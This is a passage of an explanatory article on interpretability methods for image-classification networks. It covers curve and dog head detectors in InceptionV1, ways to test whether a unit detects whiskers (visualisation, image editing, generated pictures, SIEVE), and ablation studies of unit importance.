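Suppose the arc covers five squares of the grid, and each square has a weight of +1 from the matching small-curve unit and −1 from the opposite one. A full arc at the preferred orientation gives 5, and a fragment covering two squares gives 2. An arc that matches the opposite unit in all five squares gives −5, which ReLU turns into 0. This may explain why the curve units in the layer before mixed3b respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in mixed3b don't respond to them.

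The weights also support the claim that the curve units form a family. Olah and colleagues compared four units with preferred orientations 90 degrees apart and found that the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation.

If the curve detector also responded strongly to something other than curves, it should have large weights from units that detect that other thing. Olah and colleagues found no sign of such weights, but they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, which together could have a large effect. They also simplify the calculation by ignoring one ReLU between the two layers.

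In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces take input from the curve detectors. A network that used the detectors to recognize curves would have such connections, but the connections don't show how many of the network's answers depend on the detectors.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested their explanation by using it to build curve detectors. They set the weights by hand instead of training them, and the resulting units approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. According to Shah, one researcher set about 50,000 weights without looking at the originals. Olah says that a small program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rotational symmetry made this feasible, because understanding one unit also means understanding its rotated copies. Shah estimates that this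 reduces what must be understood about 50-fold.

The hand-built detectors handled colours and textures less well than the originals. The researchers could therefore explain how a network might respond to a curve's radius and orientation, but not how it also finds curves in textures such as a tabby's coat. The trained network may also compute the same response in other ways.

### The missing curve detectors

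The ten units leave gaps between the orientations they detect. The network may have no detectors for the missing orientations, or those detectors may be directions spread over several units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. Some latents closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations in the gaps.

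One double curve detector, 3b:359, split mainly into three latents. Two responded to single curves, and the third responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on activity, the third latent's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose, which suggests that the unit combines two separate features. But the result depends on a penalty the researcher chooses, and Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples.

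*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search for families. The method uses 32 versions of each image, made up of 16 rotations and their mirror images. It trains a list of latents to predict the layer's activations for all 32 versions from its activations for the original alone. Each latent has a direction for each version, and comparing these directions shows the latent's symmetry. A curve latent's directions match only after a full turn, while a line latent's also match after half a turn.

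Vision transformers have curve detectors too, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). It found latents in a transformer's second layer that each respond to curves at a specific angle and together cover all angles.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the units and latents in InceptionV1 are fragments of a single feature. They trained an autoencoder variant that learns blocks of several directions, like the subspaces described earlier. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Most of its response to a curve at angle θ consisted of three pairs of waves.

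| Waves | Share of the block's variance | Repeats after a turn of |
|---|---|---|
| cos θ and sin θ | 59% | 360° |
| cos 2θ and sin 2θ | 18% | 180° |
| cos 3θ and sin 3θ | 12% | 120° |

Adding such waves can produce a detector for one orientation. Let d be the angle between a curve and the preferred orientation. A detector that used only cos d would respond to curves up to 90 degrees away. The sum cos d + cos 2d + cos 3d is 3 when d is 0, but it falls to 0 at 45 degrees and hardly rises above 0 after that. This resembles 3b:379, whose value was near zero for some curves about 45 degrees off. Shifting the waves could produce a detector for any orientation from the same six directions.

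Enough waves can describe any response to rotation, so Fel and colleagues also compared the block's pattern with a random baseline and found that the two were very different. If they are right, a gap in the family is only an orientation that no single unit reads out, and the family claim would be about one feature with an angle rather than ten separate detectors.

### Is unit 4b:409 a dog head detector?

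This unit is two layers after mixed3b. Feature visualisation gave evidence against Olah's alternative explanations, that it detects a snout or fur. The weights are another way to test the label.

Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. For three layers, the network has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Later units combine the two sets and respond to heads facing either way. Some of the units in between respond to a head with a neck, and their weights make them respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. A network that relied on fur, or on a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, would not need this arrangement.

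In the final step, the weights from the left-facing and right-facing head units extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts converge on the same point. More direct connections also bypass the left and right units.

If this account is right, removing the units for one direction should mainly affect how the network classifies animals facing that way. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This supports the account's claim about direction, but he writes "animals", so the unit may not be specific to dogs.

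Olah and colleagues think that arguments from weights remain easy to apply to complex features, while other tests become laborious. But these arguments are only as reliable as the labels of the earlier units. Olah said the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the first five layers. Those layers have 1,056 units, so the group understood only about a quarter of the neurons in later layers. Explaining a dog head unit therefore takes more steps, and relies on less certain labels, than explaining a curve unit.

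### From curves to ears and whiskers

Labelling images without seeing their activations works for any concept that people can recognise. Drawing test images is harder for concepts with more properties to vary. For curves, 400 drawings cover every combination of 20 radii and 20 orientations. A fan of whiskers varies in number, length, thickness, spread, curvature, contrast, direction and position on the face. With 20 values for each of these eight properties, there are about 26 billion combinations, so a researcher can test only a small sample.

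The drawings would also leave out the muzzle, unless the researcher used a three-dimensional model of a head. A model would help with ears too, because rotating a photograph doesn't show the head from a different angle. "Curve" has a fairly exact definition, but someone has to decide whether a folded or half-hidden ear counts as pointed.

Drawings can also lead to the wrong label. Unit 4a:406, in the layer after mixed3b, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and the group now thinks of it as a detector for tilted circles. A unit that responds to a drawn triangle might similarly detect ears, roofs or something else.

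Evidence from weights looks more promising for unit 372, which appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Like the curve detectors, it is in mixed3b, so the earlier units are among the best understood in the network. If the label is right, the unit should have positive weights from thin-line detectors, and the preferred angle of the lines should change across the grid to form a fan. The unit may also have a mirror-image partner for whiskers pointing right, since Olah and colleagues found that such pairs become common in the middle layers. Finding the fan and the partner would strengthen the case for the label but not prove it, because a tuft of grass can also form a fan.

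## Can test images separate whiskers from cats?

Nearly every photograph with visible whiskers shows a cat's face or one much like it, so a whisker detector and a cat-face detector respond to nearly the same photographs. The exceptions are mostly photographs of cats' faces without visible whiskers, which are probably blurred, dark or taken from far away. If a unit responds weakly to them, the reason could be the blur, darkness or distance rather than the missing whiskers. More photographs of the same kind don't solve this, so researchers need images that show whiskers alone or a clear view of a cat's face with no whiskers.

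| Test image | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that activate the unit most | What kind of picture the unit responds to | Whether it responds to the whiskers, the muzzle or the face |
| Crop, or photograph with a part covered | Which region matters | What it is in that region that matters |
| Feature visualisation | A pattern that is enough to activate the unit | Whether the unit responds to that pattern in photographs |
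| Picture generated from a text prompt | Whether pictures that fit the label activate the unit | What else the generator drew |
| Photograph edited in one feature | Whether adding or removing whiskers changes the activation | Whether the editing left traces |

### Cropping and covering

A crop of a cat's cheek tests whether the unit needs the eyes and ears. The crop has to keep its original scale. If a researcher enlarges a 50-pixel crop to 224 pixels, whiskers 2 pixels wide become 9 pixels wide, and a unit that detects thin lines may stop responding.

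Covering part of the photograph doesn't change its scale. Suppose a unit's activation is 80 for a photograph of a cat, 30 with a grey square over the whiskers and 75 with the same square over the forehead. The small drop for the forehead shows that the square's edges have little effect, so the unit depends on something near the muzzle. But the square over the whiskers also hides the nose, mouth and cheek fur.

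### How a feature visualisation is made

A feature visualisation starts from an image, usually random noise, and changes its pixels to raise a unit's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic step:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation, and η is the step size. For each pixel, the gradient ∂a/∂x gives how fast the activation changes as that pixel gets brighter.

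The edge unit from the first section has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, and its gradient before ReLU is those weights. If every pixel starts at 0.5 (grey) and η = 0.1, one step darkens the left column to 0.4 and brightens the right column to 0.6, which raises the total from 0 to 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white and the total is 3, the highest possible. For a unit in a later layer, the gradient changes at every step, so the procedure can stop at an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

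Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that without further restrictions, the result often looks like fine-grained noise. They therefore rotate, rescale and crop the image at random after each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises the latents of a sparse autoencoder, also subtracts two penalties from the activation, one for large pixel values and one for total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels).

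The second penalty favours thick shapes over thin lines, so a visualisation of a whisker unit could show too few whiskers. On a plain background, a white line 30 pixels long and 1 pixel wide has a total variation of 62. A bar of the same length but 10 pixels wide has only 80, although it covers ten times the area. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that hand-designed restrictions may bias the result.

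### How visualisations can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their visualisations had nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. Their first method relies on the fact that visualisations don't look like photographs. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, which it did with 99.5% accuracy, and built it into InceptionV1. In simplified form, the altered unit computes

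A = ReLU(F − kE) + ReLU(D − k(1 − E))

where F is the original unit, D is a decoy, k is a very large number, and E is 0 for a photograph and 1 for a visualisation. If F is 12, D is 7 and k is 1,000, the unit gives 12 for a photograph and 7 for a visualisation. Optimising A therefore produces the decoy's picture, which could be anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

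Their second method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component that switches on only at such extreme values. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody is likely to have tampered with a network that a researcher trained herself, so the results for unaltered networks matter more here. Geirhos and colleagues showed InceptionV1 visualisations of its output units and photographs of the same classes, and compared the activations in earlier layers. Through the first two-thirds of the network, a visualisation of a crocodile was about as similar to photographs of crocodiles as photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

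This is a good reason to distrust visualisations of late units, but a weaker reason to distrust those of unit 372, the apparent whisker detector, because the experiment visualised only output units and unit 372 is in the fifth layer. Drawings and photographs agreed with the visualisations of the curve detectors in that layer.

Some channels never activate on any ImageNet training photograph, yet their visualisations look like those of other channels. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 of these in ResNet-50, or 0.7% of its channels, and none in InceptionV1. If the visualisation of such a channel showed whiskers, we would learn nothing from it about how the network handles photographs of cats.

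Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a function's highest and lowest points are not enough to predict its other values. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 100 on the same picture of whiskers and their minimum of 0 on the same blank image, but one gives 5 for a car wheel and the other gives 95. Someone who sees only the two extreme images can't tell these units apart, and the safest guess for the wheel is 50. The proof covers neural networks in general and even much simpler functions. It concerns the worst case, though, and a researcher can always measure the response to a wheel directly. Geirhos and colleagues don't consider feature visualisation a dead end.

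### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If a visualisation shows what causes a unit to fire, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph will affect the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with units from InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a 90-pixel square. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would give 50%.

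| What participants saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine feature visualisations | 67% |
| Nine photographs that strongly activate the unit | 66% to 67% |
| Nothing | 60% |

Mixing the two kinds of image, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, gave similar results. The two lead researchers, who knew the task well, did at most 6 points better than the other participants. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, without any information about the unit, was correct 63% of the time.

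The visualisations helped, but no more than ordinary photographs did. The task was also fairly coarse, because a 90-pixel square covers 16% of a photograph 224 pixels wide, enough to hide a cat's whole muzzle. A participant who mistook a whisker unit for a muzzle unit would usually still have answered correctly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version of the task with 174 participants, in which the choice of visualisation method did affect accuracy. That version used output units, which are easier to name than units in the middle of a network.

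*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks or more training data make units easier to understand. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Across nine networks and 767 units, no newer network did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and did worse with visualisations for every network tested with both.

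The new photographs in that test came from the extremes of each unit's range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones for ResNet-50, accuracy fell sharply, and with visualisations it was close to chance. This matters for whiskers because the interesting cases, such as a cat with faint whiskers, are rarely at the extremes.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaced the 2023 study's participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's scores at 0.80, and it could be run on more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet again scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet better tended to score lower. An exploratory test found no systematic difference between sparse autoencoders' latents and the original units.

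The other study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found a flaw in the task itself. It repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out an answer. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, so the transformer now ranks higher.

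Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw a visualisation, nine photographs and heatmaps of where a latent was active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph, or described it in words. The median click score was 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Four newer general-purpose models of the same size class scored between 71 and 80. The scores did not correlate significantly with performance on other tasks, but six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

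DINOv2 had the lowest click score, yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of its latents than of any other model's. A researcher's feeling that a unit obviously detects whiskers is therefore poor evidence that it does. A correct click is also limited evidence, because whiskers and muzzles are in the same place, so the click may not show which one the unit detects.

### Generating pictures from the label

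A text-to-image model can supply new pictures for any label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates pictures from a unit's label and compares how strongly the unit activates on them and on ordinary photographs. One of its scores is AUC, which here is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a photograph does.

The method was tested on output units, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had an average between 0.44 and 0.49. The units responded similarly to generated pictures and photographs of the same class, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones. The wording of the prompt affected how closely the pictures resembled photographs. Vague labels such as "white areas" scored badly, perhaps partly because they are hard to draw.

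The main difficulty with whiskers is that a prompt for them will usually produce the whole cat. Suppose 48 of 50 pictures generated for "whiskers" show a cat's face, and none of the comparison photographs do. A perfect cat-face detector would score those 48 above every photograph and the other two about the same as the photographs, so the label "whiskers" would get an AUC of 0.98.

A better comparison uses pictures that differ mainly in the concept. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) uses a language model to write pairs of captions. One caption includes the concept but leaves out a closely related concept, and the other does the reverse. Someone testing a whisker unit could generate pictures from "a walrus with long whiskers" and "a walrus with long tusks". They would still have to check the pictures, because the image generator may give both walruses whiskers.

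### SIEVE and the unit with the curly coat

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, combine a search for labels with a test on generated pictures. Their method, SIEVE, works on the layer just before the output:

1. For each unit, divide the 99th percentile of its activations on a set of photographs by the median. Keep the unit only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, usually 10.

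2. Take the 20 photographs that activate the unit most and crop each to the region of highest activation.

3. Group similar crops into clusters, since a unit may respond to several kinds of thing.

4. Use CLIP to compare each cluster with a fixed list of concepts, and keep the two that fit best.

5. Generate pictures of each concept with a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, and measure the share that activate the unit above a threshold. This share is the activation rate.

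6. Discard concepts whose activation rate is below the average.

The first step removes units that respond to nearly everything. A unit with a median activation of 0.1 and a 99th percentile of 2 has a 99th-percentile-to-median ratio of 20 and stays in. If its median were 0.5, the ratio would be 4 and the method would drop it. The threshold in step 5 is the activation that only 1% of the original photographs exceed.

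The main example is unit 162 of a ResNet-18. The photographs that activated it most strongly suggested two labels, "small round beards" (also called "small round whiskers" in the paper) and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for pictures of the first and 0.98 for pictures of the second, so Ji and colleagues rejected the first label and accepted the second.

The test did catch a label that looked plausible from the photographs. But 0.26 is 26 times the rate for ordinary photographs, so something in the beard pictures activates the unit fairly often. Perhaps some of them showed animals with curly coats. The prompt behind the 0.98 has the same weakness as a prompt for whiskers, because a generator asked for a curly dense coat may well draw a poodle. A poodle detector would then pass as a detector of curly coats. Testing the unit on curly-coated sheep and on poodles with their coats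 clipped short would help separate the two.

Ji and colleagues report that their concepts activate the corresponding units about 1.5 times as often as concepts from the best earlier method. The average activation rates below are for ResNet-50, with common English words as the concept list for SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect.

| Method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
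| SIEVE without the final check | 72.9% |
| SIEVE | 86.3% |

This comparison favours SIEVE, which drops units in step 1 and low-scoring concepts in step 6, then recomputes the average over what remains. If four labels have rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, their average is 0.6. Discarding the two below that average raises it to 0.9 without improving any label. Ji and colleagues do not report applying the same filters to the earlier methods or scoring those methods on the same units. Without the final check, SIEVE's advantage over CLIP-Dissect falls from 1.5 times to 1.26 times, and the lower figure still covers only the units that passed step 1. A fair comparison would score every method on the same units and report how many units each method leaves without a label.

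### Changing a latent and redrawing the photograph

Another approach changes the network's activations and turns the result back into an image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, did this with sparse autoencoders trained on two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. To change one latent, they modify the activations h of an image patch:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

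Here z is the latent's activation in that patch, w is its direction, and γ scales its contribution. Setting γ = 1 leaves the contribution unchanged, γ = 0 removes it, and γ = 2 doubles it. The edit applies only to the patches where the latent is most active. A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct images from such activations, then produces an image from the edited ones.

The photographs that most activated one latent showed birds with pale tail feathers, but they would also have fitted a latent for the tail's pose or for birds in flight. Increasing the latent turned the tail bright white, which favours the pale-feather interpretation. Similar evidence for a supposed whisker latent would be that changing it makes the whiskers fade or thicken while the rest of the face stays the same.

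The researchers tested whether these pictures help by giving a language model the evidence about a latent and asking which of two similar photographs would activate that latent more. The table shows the language model's accuracy for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% |
| The same, plus redrawn images | 68.2% |
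| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% |
| All three | 74.8% |

Adding the redrawn images to both kinds of photograph helped in seven of eight combinations of model and image collection, by up to 1.8 points. Adding weakly activating photographs helped more, and these don't have to be generated.

When the researchers fed the redrawn images back into the network, the latent had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for latents that summarise the whole image, which the researchers changed indirectly through groups of patch latents. The decoder could also confound the test if it learned from photographs in which whiskers come with cats, because it might draw a more catlike face when only the whiskers should change. Redrawn images are therefore better for suggesting a label than for confirming one.

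### A test set for a whisker unit

Editing photographs directly avoids the decoder and allows a test like the one the synCUB pairs provide for birds. The images below test unit 372, which should respond only to whiskers that point left. Mirroring an ordinary photograph of a cat facing the camera would not test this, because the mirrored cat would still have whiskers pointing left. The first image therefore keeps only the left-pointing whiskers.

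| Test image | Detector of left-pointing whiskers | Cat-face detector | Detector of any left-pointing fan of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera, with only left-pointing whiskers | High | High | High |
| Same cat, those whiskers painted out | Low | High | Low |
| Same cat with its whiskers, a patch of forehead repainted | High | High | High |
| First image mirrored | Low | High | Low |
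| The same fan of lines on a cushion | Low | Low | High |
| Seal with only left-pointing whiskers | High | Low | High |
| Same seal, those whiskers painted out | Low | Low | Low |

The cat with its whiskers removed, the mirrored cat and the whiskered seal each distinguish a whisker detector from a cat-face detector. Only the cushion distinguishes a whisker detector from a unit that responds to any fan of thin lines. Repainting the forehead tests whether editing alone lowers the activation. Adding whiskers to cats that had none visible also tests for effects of editing, because traces of editing should change the activation in the same direction whether the editor adds or removes whiskers.

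Real units will probably fall between the columns, so the sizes of the changes matter. Suppose a unit's average activation is 80 for cats with whiskers and 20 for the same cats without them, and 50 for cushions with the fan and 5 for plain cushions. The fan adds 60 on a cat and 45 on a cushion. Three-quarters of the effect therefore occurs without a face, so "fan of thin lines, especially on a face" would be a better label than "whiskers".

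A few dozen animals would be enough to detect a consistent effect. If painting out the whiskers made no difference, the activation would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of it falling in all of 20 independent pairs would be about one in a million. The animals should vary in coat colour, pose and distance. Their whiskers must still be visible after the image is shrunk to the network's input size, because otherwise the researcher may be painting out lines that the network never received.

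## Does the network use the detector it contains?

Edited photographs can show what a unit detects, but not how much the network's answers depend on it. Weights and TCAV scores give only partial evidence of this dependence, so researchers switch the unit off (ablation) or set it to a chosen value (steering) and see how the answers change.

### Switching off a whisker unit

An ablation takes five steps.

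1. Choose photographs that played no part in finding the unit, and record the network's answers.

2. Fix the unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, at every position in every image.

3. Run the later layers again, without any retraining.

4. Compare the answers before and after, separately for each class.

5. Repeat with other units from the same layer, to see how much damage is normal.

A direction v of length 1 needs a small calculation, which removes the part of the layer's activations h that lies along it:

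h′ = h − (h · v)v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), the reading along v is 7. Subtracting 7v gives h′ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along v is 0. Steering instead sets h′ = h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it.

If the network uses whiskers to recognise cats, switching off the whisker unit should hurt cat recognition more than car recognition. Switching off a unit for fur or muzzles would do the same, so the comparison between cats with visible whiskers and cats with hidden whiskers matters more. The accuracies below are invented.

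| Photographs | Whole network | Whisker unit off | Another unit off (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with visible whiskers | 90% | 78% | 89% |
| Cats with hidden whiskers | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Cars | 92% | 92% | 91% |

The unit matters for cats whose whiskers show, but hardly at all for other cats. If both groups had lost 12 points, the unit would probably carry some other information about cats.

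Accuracy can miss some effects of the ablation. If the network's probability for "cat" falls from 98% to 80%, its answer stays the same, so it helps to record the class scores too. Photographs with hidden whiskers also tend to be harder to classify, and a small change in score can more easily change the answer for a hard photograph. Pairing each photograph with a copy that has the whiskers painted out avoids most of this problem, because the same cat appears in both groups.

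The constant at which a unit is fixed also affects the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, possibly because zero is an ordinary value for a unit that rarely fires. If a whisker unit gives 50 at 2% of positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1, and fixing it at 1 gives later layers a weak whisker signal at every position.

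### Are "cat neurons" more important than others?

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that prefer one class matter more to a network than units with no clear preference. They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They scored each unit's class selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), the formula called CCMAS earlier. Then they set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

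Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

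These results average over all classes, which can hide large losses in a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and measured accuracy for each class separately. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, those two losses together lower overall accuracy by only 38/365, or 0.1 points. A whisker unit in an ImageNet network would be just as easy to overlook. If removing it lowered accuracy by 20 points for each of five cat breeds, overall accuracy would fall by 0.1 points.

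For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing one of them lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the same layer, and accuracy on the worst-hit class fell less. Within the layer, removing a more selective unit lowered accuracy more on its worst-hit class but less overall.

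Both groups' measurements can be right. Someone who wants to make a network smaller cares about overall accuracy, and selectivity is a bad guide to which units to keep. The whisker hypothesis is about cats, so the relevant measure is accuracy on cats alone. Averaging across classes explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, since each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the total.

### The units behind "ski resort"

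Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on the VGG-16 scene classifier whose units they had matched to concepts. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time, and ranked the units by how much this reduced accuracy on a single class. For "ski resort", the top four units were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed groups of units and measured how accurately the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

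| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, and the network could hardly do it without them. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced average single-class accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the accuracy loss on new ones.

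They also traced what happened when a tiny, deliberate change to the pixels made the network classify an image of a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas fired where there were no such objects.

The match between labels and classes is less certain, because people judged it after seeing the results. "Snow" fits a ski resort specifically, but "tree" and "house" would seem to fit many outdoor scenes. In a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a unit's Network Dissection scores, which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right 39% of the time on units from two networks that it had not seen. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, though guessing only the most common answers would do better if the same few classes were hurt most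 by the removal of many units.

For whiskers, the equivalent test would be to list in advance the classes that the network should get worse at recognizing, such as cats, seals and otters, and then check where they rank among all 1,000.

### Training a network to have fewer selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a unit it was built around. It can't show whether the network had to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, approached that question by changing the training. They added a term to the loss:

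loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity)

Training makes the loss as small as possible, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
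| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1 point lower |

Encouraging selectivity even a little was harmful, and at the strongest setting ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Meta AI (2020), the two researchers' employer, compared selective units to a car's exhaust, which is related to speed but doesn't propel the car. It also reported that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images.

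Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single units to directions. They searched each layer for the directions with the highest class selectivity and found that this selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. A network with few selective units may therefore still contain selective directions near its output, and a researcher who checked only units would miss them.

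The experiment shows that a network can do without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, and the ski resort results suggest that it does. A whisker detector also isn't especially class-selective. In a network with ten classes, a perfect whisker unit might average 9 for cats, dogs and seals and 0 for the other seven. Its average over the nine classes other than cats would be 2, so its selectivity would be (9 − 2)/(9 + 2), or 0.64, compared with 1 for a unit that fires only for cats. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

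### When removing a unit changes nothing

A null result from ablating one unit is hard to interpret because the network may have another unit that detects the same feature. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 6 points in a photograph's class scores, and two whisker units contribute 4 points each to that lead. Removing either unit alone leaves "cat" ahead by 2, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. Removing both puts "dog" ahead by 2.

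There is evidence for such copies. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that several units represent some features redundantly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed Morcos and colleagues' findings for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several units together.

Testing every group of units is impractical, since a layer of 512 units has about 131,000 pairs and 22 million groups of three. Zhou and colleagues instead built groups greedily, at each step adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups of the same size had a negligible effect. For whiskers, a researcher could simultaneously remove every unit and direction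 that passed the earlier tests, and compare the result with removing random groups of equal size.

Other parts of the network can also compensate for a removed unit. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with half of the last convolutional layer's units switched off at random in each training batch, the network spread class information over the whole layer, and removing one unit did much less damage to any class. Single units in the previous layer became more important. Retraining after an ablation hides even more of the damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a network that, with retraining, could recover to within 4 points of its original performance after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. A test of what the network currently uses therefore has to leave out retraining.

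### The blue jay that became a nutcracker

A sparse autoencoder allows the same kind of test on a latent. The intervention has six steps.

1. Run the photograph through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activations x of each patch.

2. Use the autoencoder to turn x into a list of latent activations z.

3. Reconstruct x from that list, and keep the reconstruction error e.

4. Change one entry in the list, for example by setting it to zero.

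5. Reconstruct the activations from the changed list.

6. Add e back, pass the result to the later layers, and read the new answer.

Steps 3 and 6 ensure that nothing changes except the chosen latent. Otherwise the answer might change only because the autoencoder is inaccurate.

In 2025, researchers applied this to CLIP with a simple bird classifier on top. In a photograph of a blue jay, they found a latent that also fired on blue feathers in other pictures. When they suppressed it, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey relative of the jay. The documentation for their software, saev's *Module contrib.classification*, lists the highest probabilities before and after. The last column gives the probabilities we would expect if suppressing the latent had lowered only the blue jay's score, with the lost probability divided among the other species in proportion to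 their original probabilities.

| Species | Before | After | Expected if only the blue jay's score changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 49% | 10% | 10% |
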